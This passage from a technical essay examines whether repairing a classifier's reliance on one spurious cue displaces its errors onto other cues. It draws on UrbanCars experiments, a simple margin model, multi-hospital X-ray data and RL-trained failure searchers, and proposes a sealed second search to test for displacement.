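A random sample of all inputs would be a poor way to look for the harm too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from an error rate of $p_0$ to $p_1$, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs a test of about

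$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

inputs. Detecting the rise from 7.5% to 7.7% takes about 275,000. Detecting the rise from 5% to 8% on the unsearched inputs alone takes about 1,060. (Both numbers are lower if the two models answer the same inputs, since they share many errors.) If the 270 new errors all fall in one slice of 900 inputs, the error rate there rises by 30 points, which a second search could notice quickly if it covered that slice.

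### What happens to the cue that nobody repaired

The figures above are invented. The most direct evidence that something like this happens comes from experiments where researchers know every spurious cue in the data, so they can reduce a model's reliance on one cue and track its reliance on the others.

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset for this. Each image shows a car against a background with another object beside it, and the classifier labels the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car in 95% of images (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and so does the object (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). Both cues match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

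They then applied repair methods that need cue labels, but supplied labels for only one of the two cues. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. "Discarding" is the balancing method that Idrissi and colleagues tested.

| Method | Cue with labels | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
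| Group DRO | background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Discarding | background | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Discarding | object | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |

In all six repairs, accuracy rose on cars where only the labelled cue was unusual and fell on cars where only the other cue was unusual. The drops after last-layer retraining were three or four points and could be due to chance, but the other drops were far too large for that.

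Discarding with object labels caused the same problem as in the invented example. A developer who tested only cars with unusual objects would see accuracy rise from 57% to 63%, but average accuracy over all four combinations, weighted equally, fell from about 74% to 64%. One likely reason is that discarding left about 800 of the 8,000 training images, and the background still predicted the label in 95% of those.

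When the methods had labels for both cues, neither gap grew, although accuracy on images like the training data dropped from 97.6% to between 71% and 92%.

One of the methods they tested, Just Train Twice, resembles repair on mined failures. It trains a model briefly, records the training images that the model gets wrong, and trains again with those images counted many times. When failures were recorded after one epoch, accuracy on cars with unusual backgrounds rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, but accuracy on cars with unusual objects fell from 86.4% to 82.6%. When failures were recorded after two epochs, the effect reversed, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell to 71.3%. The network learns the background first. After one epoch, its answers matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Recording the failures one epoch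 later therefore changed which cue the repair weakened and which it strengthened.

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and found the same pattern for Just Train Twice. The shortfall on unusual backgrounds shrank from 8.3 points to 1.2, while the one on unusual objects grew from 10.1 to 16.4, with a spread of almost five points over three runs. Another method, ShortcutProbe, kept both shortfalls near three points without cue labels, so amplification isn't inevitable.

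The ImageNet results are weaker than the UrbanCars ones. Repainting training images in the style of artworks made a ResNet-50 rely less on texture, but Li and colleagues report that it also relied more on the watermark, perhaps because the watermark survives the repainting. They measure this reliance by how much adding the watermark raises accuracy on cartons, which went from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has 50 validation images of cartons, so the 6-point difference is three images. Several of the other amplifications they count on ImageNet are changes of 1% to 6% in a gap.

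### Why removing one cue can hurt

Alavi analyses a simplified classifier that adds up evidence. The object itself contributes a strength $s_c$ towards the right answer. Each cue *j* that the repair has not removed contributes its strength $s_j$ towards the right answer when it matches the label and against it when it doesn't:

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

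The classifier is right when *M* is above zero. Suppose the car's shape has strength 1.5, the background 2.0 and the object beside the car 1.8, and a repair removes the object cue completely.

| Cars | Share of training data | *M* before | *M* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 90.25% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Only background unusual | 4.75% | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Only object unusual | 4.75% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
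| Both unusual | 0.25% | −2.3 | −0.5 |

Before the repair, the classifier is wrong only on the 0.25% of cars where both cues mislead it. After the repair, it is wrong on every car with an unusual background, or 5% of the data, because the object cue no longer outweighs the background. These new errors are true displacement, and a search that varies only the object would miss them.

The repair still helped, because it raised the worst value of *M* from −2.3 to −0.5. Removing the background as well would bring every car to 1.5. Alavi proves that, in his model, removing another cue never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, even when it breaks a group that was fine. Not every cue has to be removed, as long as the object's own strength exceeds the combined strength of the cues that remain.

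His experiments fit this account, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment, he trained a small network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in tiny pictures with eight artificial cues. Removing four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. For the bird photographs, he used a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the losses were much smaller. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8%, depending on which cue was removed, and to 98.2% when both were removed.

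The difference probably comes from how well each network recognises the animal without the cues. In a version of the cat and dog task with four cues, Alavi estimates that the animal alone supports about 73% accuracy, so much of the networks' accuracy had depended on the cues. A repair should therefore move the most errors elsewhere in models that are worst at recognising the object itself, which are also the models that most need repair.

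His paper is a single-author preprint, and he discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and helped write the code. The agreement with Li and colleagues on UrbanCars is better evidence than the theory alone.

### Removing several cues at once

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several last layers on one shared network. Each last layer sees training images with a single kind of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds or repainted textures, and one sees unaltered images. Another small classifier estimates which alteration *d* a new image most resembles, and the model weights the scores accordingly:

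$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d\mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

The last layers are kept separate because an alteration that reduces a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. On UrbanCars, the method reached 94.6% accuracy on cars with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% on cars with unusual objects and 90.8% when both were unusual. On ImageNet, it reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds together. When the researchers averaged the last layers instead, most of the reduction in watermark reliance disappeared.

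The developer has to know every cue in advance to create the alterations, so the method can't protect against undiscovered cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known cues can push a model towards unknown ones and that the usual tests check only the known ones. *MiMu* (2025), another remedy for several cues at once, leaves how the cues interact to future work.

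Alavi's method searches for cues, repairs the model and searches again until it finds nothing new. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars reached 94.1% with exact edits, made by recomposing each image from its parts, and 72.0% with edits from an image generator. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but across his datasets only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background. Repairs with generated data can therefore fail even when the edits leave the object intact.

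### When the new data bring a cue with them

A repair can also create a new cue. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four public collections. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both than a model trained on data from one of them. X-rays carry marks specific to their hospital, so if a disease is more common in one hospital's data, the model can use those marks to guess the diagnosis.

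The extra hospital made the training data more like the test data, so the usual advice would have been to add it. Making the disease equally common in both sources sometimes removed the problem, but not always. Targeted data carry the same risk, because they usually come from a new source and contain mostly one label or one condition. Snowy stop signs from a web search can teach a car-camera detector to associate web photographs with stop signs, much as generated pictures can teach it to rely on the generator's traces. A second search on web photographs would not reveal this, because the association holds in those photographs.

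### Searchers that learn from the current model

Search methods that train against a particular model could in principle adapt as that model changes. Papers on two recent methods of this kind report how the results change over successive rounds.

*FuzzingRL* trains a VLM with 7 billion weights to write questions that a VLM with 32 billion gets wrong. It varies the wording in eight ways, for instance by adding a negation or an imaginary condition, and covers 24 abilities such as counting and reading signs. In each round, the smaller model writes several questions about the same image and ability, and is then trained to write more questions like those the larger model got wrong. After four rounds, the larger model's accuracy on the questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%.

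The researchers also put the questions to other VLMs. Failures in those models peaked at about the fourth round and could decline afterwards, while failures in the target kept rising, because the question writer had begun to specialise in the target's weaknesses. If a team trains a searcher against the original model and then runs it on the repaired one, some of the drop in failures may occur only because the searcher no longer fits the model, so it has to be trained again against each version.

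*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* trains a question writer by rewarding valid questions that the target model gets wrong and that differ from earlier successes. Of the trained writer's valid questions, 47.6% exposed an error, compared with 32.2% for the same writer without training. Questions about recognising identities and spotting anomalies became common only late in training, after easier-to-find failures had run out. The target model never changed, so these failures had been there from the start. If a developer had repaired the model halfway through, it would have looked as though the repair had moved failures to these areas. Ruling this out requires running the search for equally long on the original model.

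The failure rate also depends heavily on the searcher. When the researchers removed the two rewards for variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questions covered 108 skills instead of 126 because the writer kept reusing a few templates. A VLM with 8 billion weights failed 23.5% of a small writer's questions on reading user interfaces and 50.0% of a larger writer's. The trained writers also missed six skills, including matching images to captions, on which simpler searches had found failures. A fall in the failure rate after a repair may therefore reflect a weak or narrow search.

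Neither searcher was run on a repaired model. Both drew their images from COCO, so using one to check the other would still miss the kinds of photograph that COCO lacks.

Alavi reran his search on repaired classifiers, and at first it raised false alarms. It flagged 9 of 28 edits to cues that the repair had dealt with, and 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one forest for another. The search uses images on which the model is unusually confident or unsure, and almost any large edit to those images shifts the model's score. When he compared each edit with a placebo of the same type, the false alarms dropped to zero. Without such a comparison, a retest of a repaired model may report failures that don't exist.

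### A sealed second search

A decisive test for displacement would use a second discovery method that played no part in the repair:

1. Before the repair, choose a method that shares as little as possible with the first. It should draw on other images and use different models to write and judge the tests. If the first search used CLIP to find web photographs, the second could examine car-camera footage with people proposing the slices.
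2. Fix its settings and budget, and keep it sealed until the repair is finished, so that nobody can train or tune on what it finds.
3. Run it separately on the original model, the repaired model and the control arm, with the same budget and several random seeds each.
4. Write down the slices that each run finds, and collect fresh inputs for every slice without regard to whether any model fails on them.
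5. Have people label these inputs without seeing any model's answers, and then test all three models on all of them.

The fourth step is necessary because the search on the repaired model returns only inputs that the repaired model gets wrong, so the original model will look better on those inputs even if the two are equally good. Fresh inputs remove that bias, and the error rates can then be interpreted as follows.

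| Original | Control arm | Repaired | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | Missed or unmasked failure |
| low | low | high | Displacement caused by the targeted data |
| low | high | high | Damage from further training in general |
| high | high | low | The targeted repair reached this slice too |

The number of inputs per slice depends on what the team wants to claim. If a model makes no errors on *n* randomly drawn inputs, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

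$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no failures in 300 trials bounds the failure rate at about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials. These bounds require inputs drawn at random from the slice, so they don't apply when an adaptive search stops after 300 attempts without finding a failure.

Testing 20 slices requires a stricter standard because each 95% bound has up to a one in 20 chance of being wrong. If all 20 bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure bound a slice's failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about three times in 300, so a person should check every recorded failure. Detecting a rise in a slice's error rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 inputs per model, by the same formula as before.

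Twenty slices of 300 inputs require 6,000 labelled items, because the same items can be used for all three models. One researcher labelled less than half that many for Qi and Wang's unconditioned test, but a company that runs a detector on public roads could label 6,000.

None of the repair studies discussed so far ran this test. Qi and Wang came closest in some respects, but they did not use a different method to search the repaired model for new failures. The AuditDM researchers retrained their auditors and Alavi repeated his searches, but neither switched to a different method.
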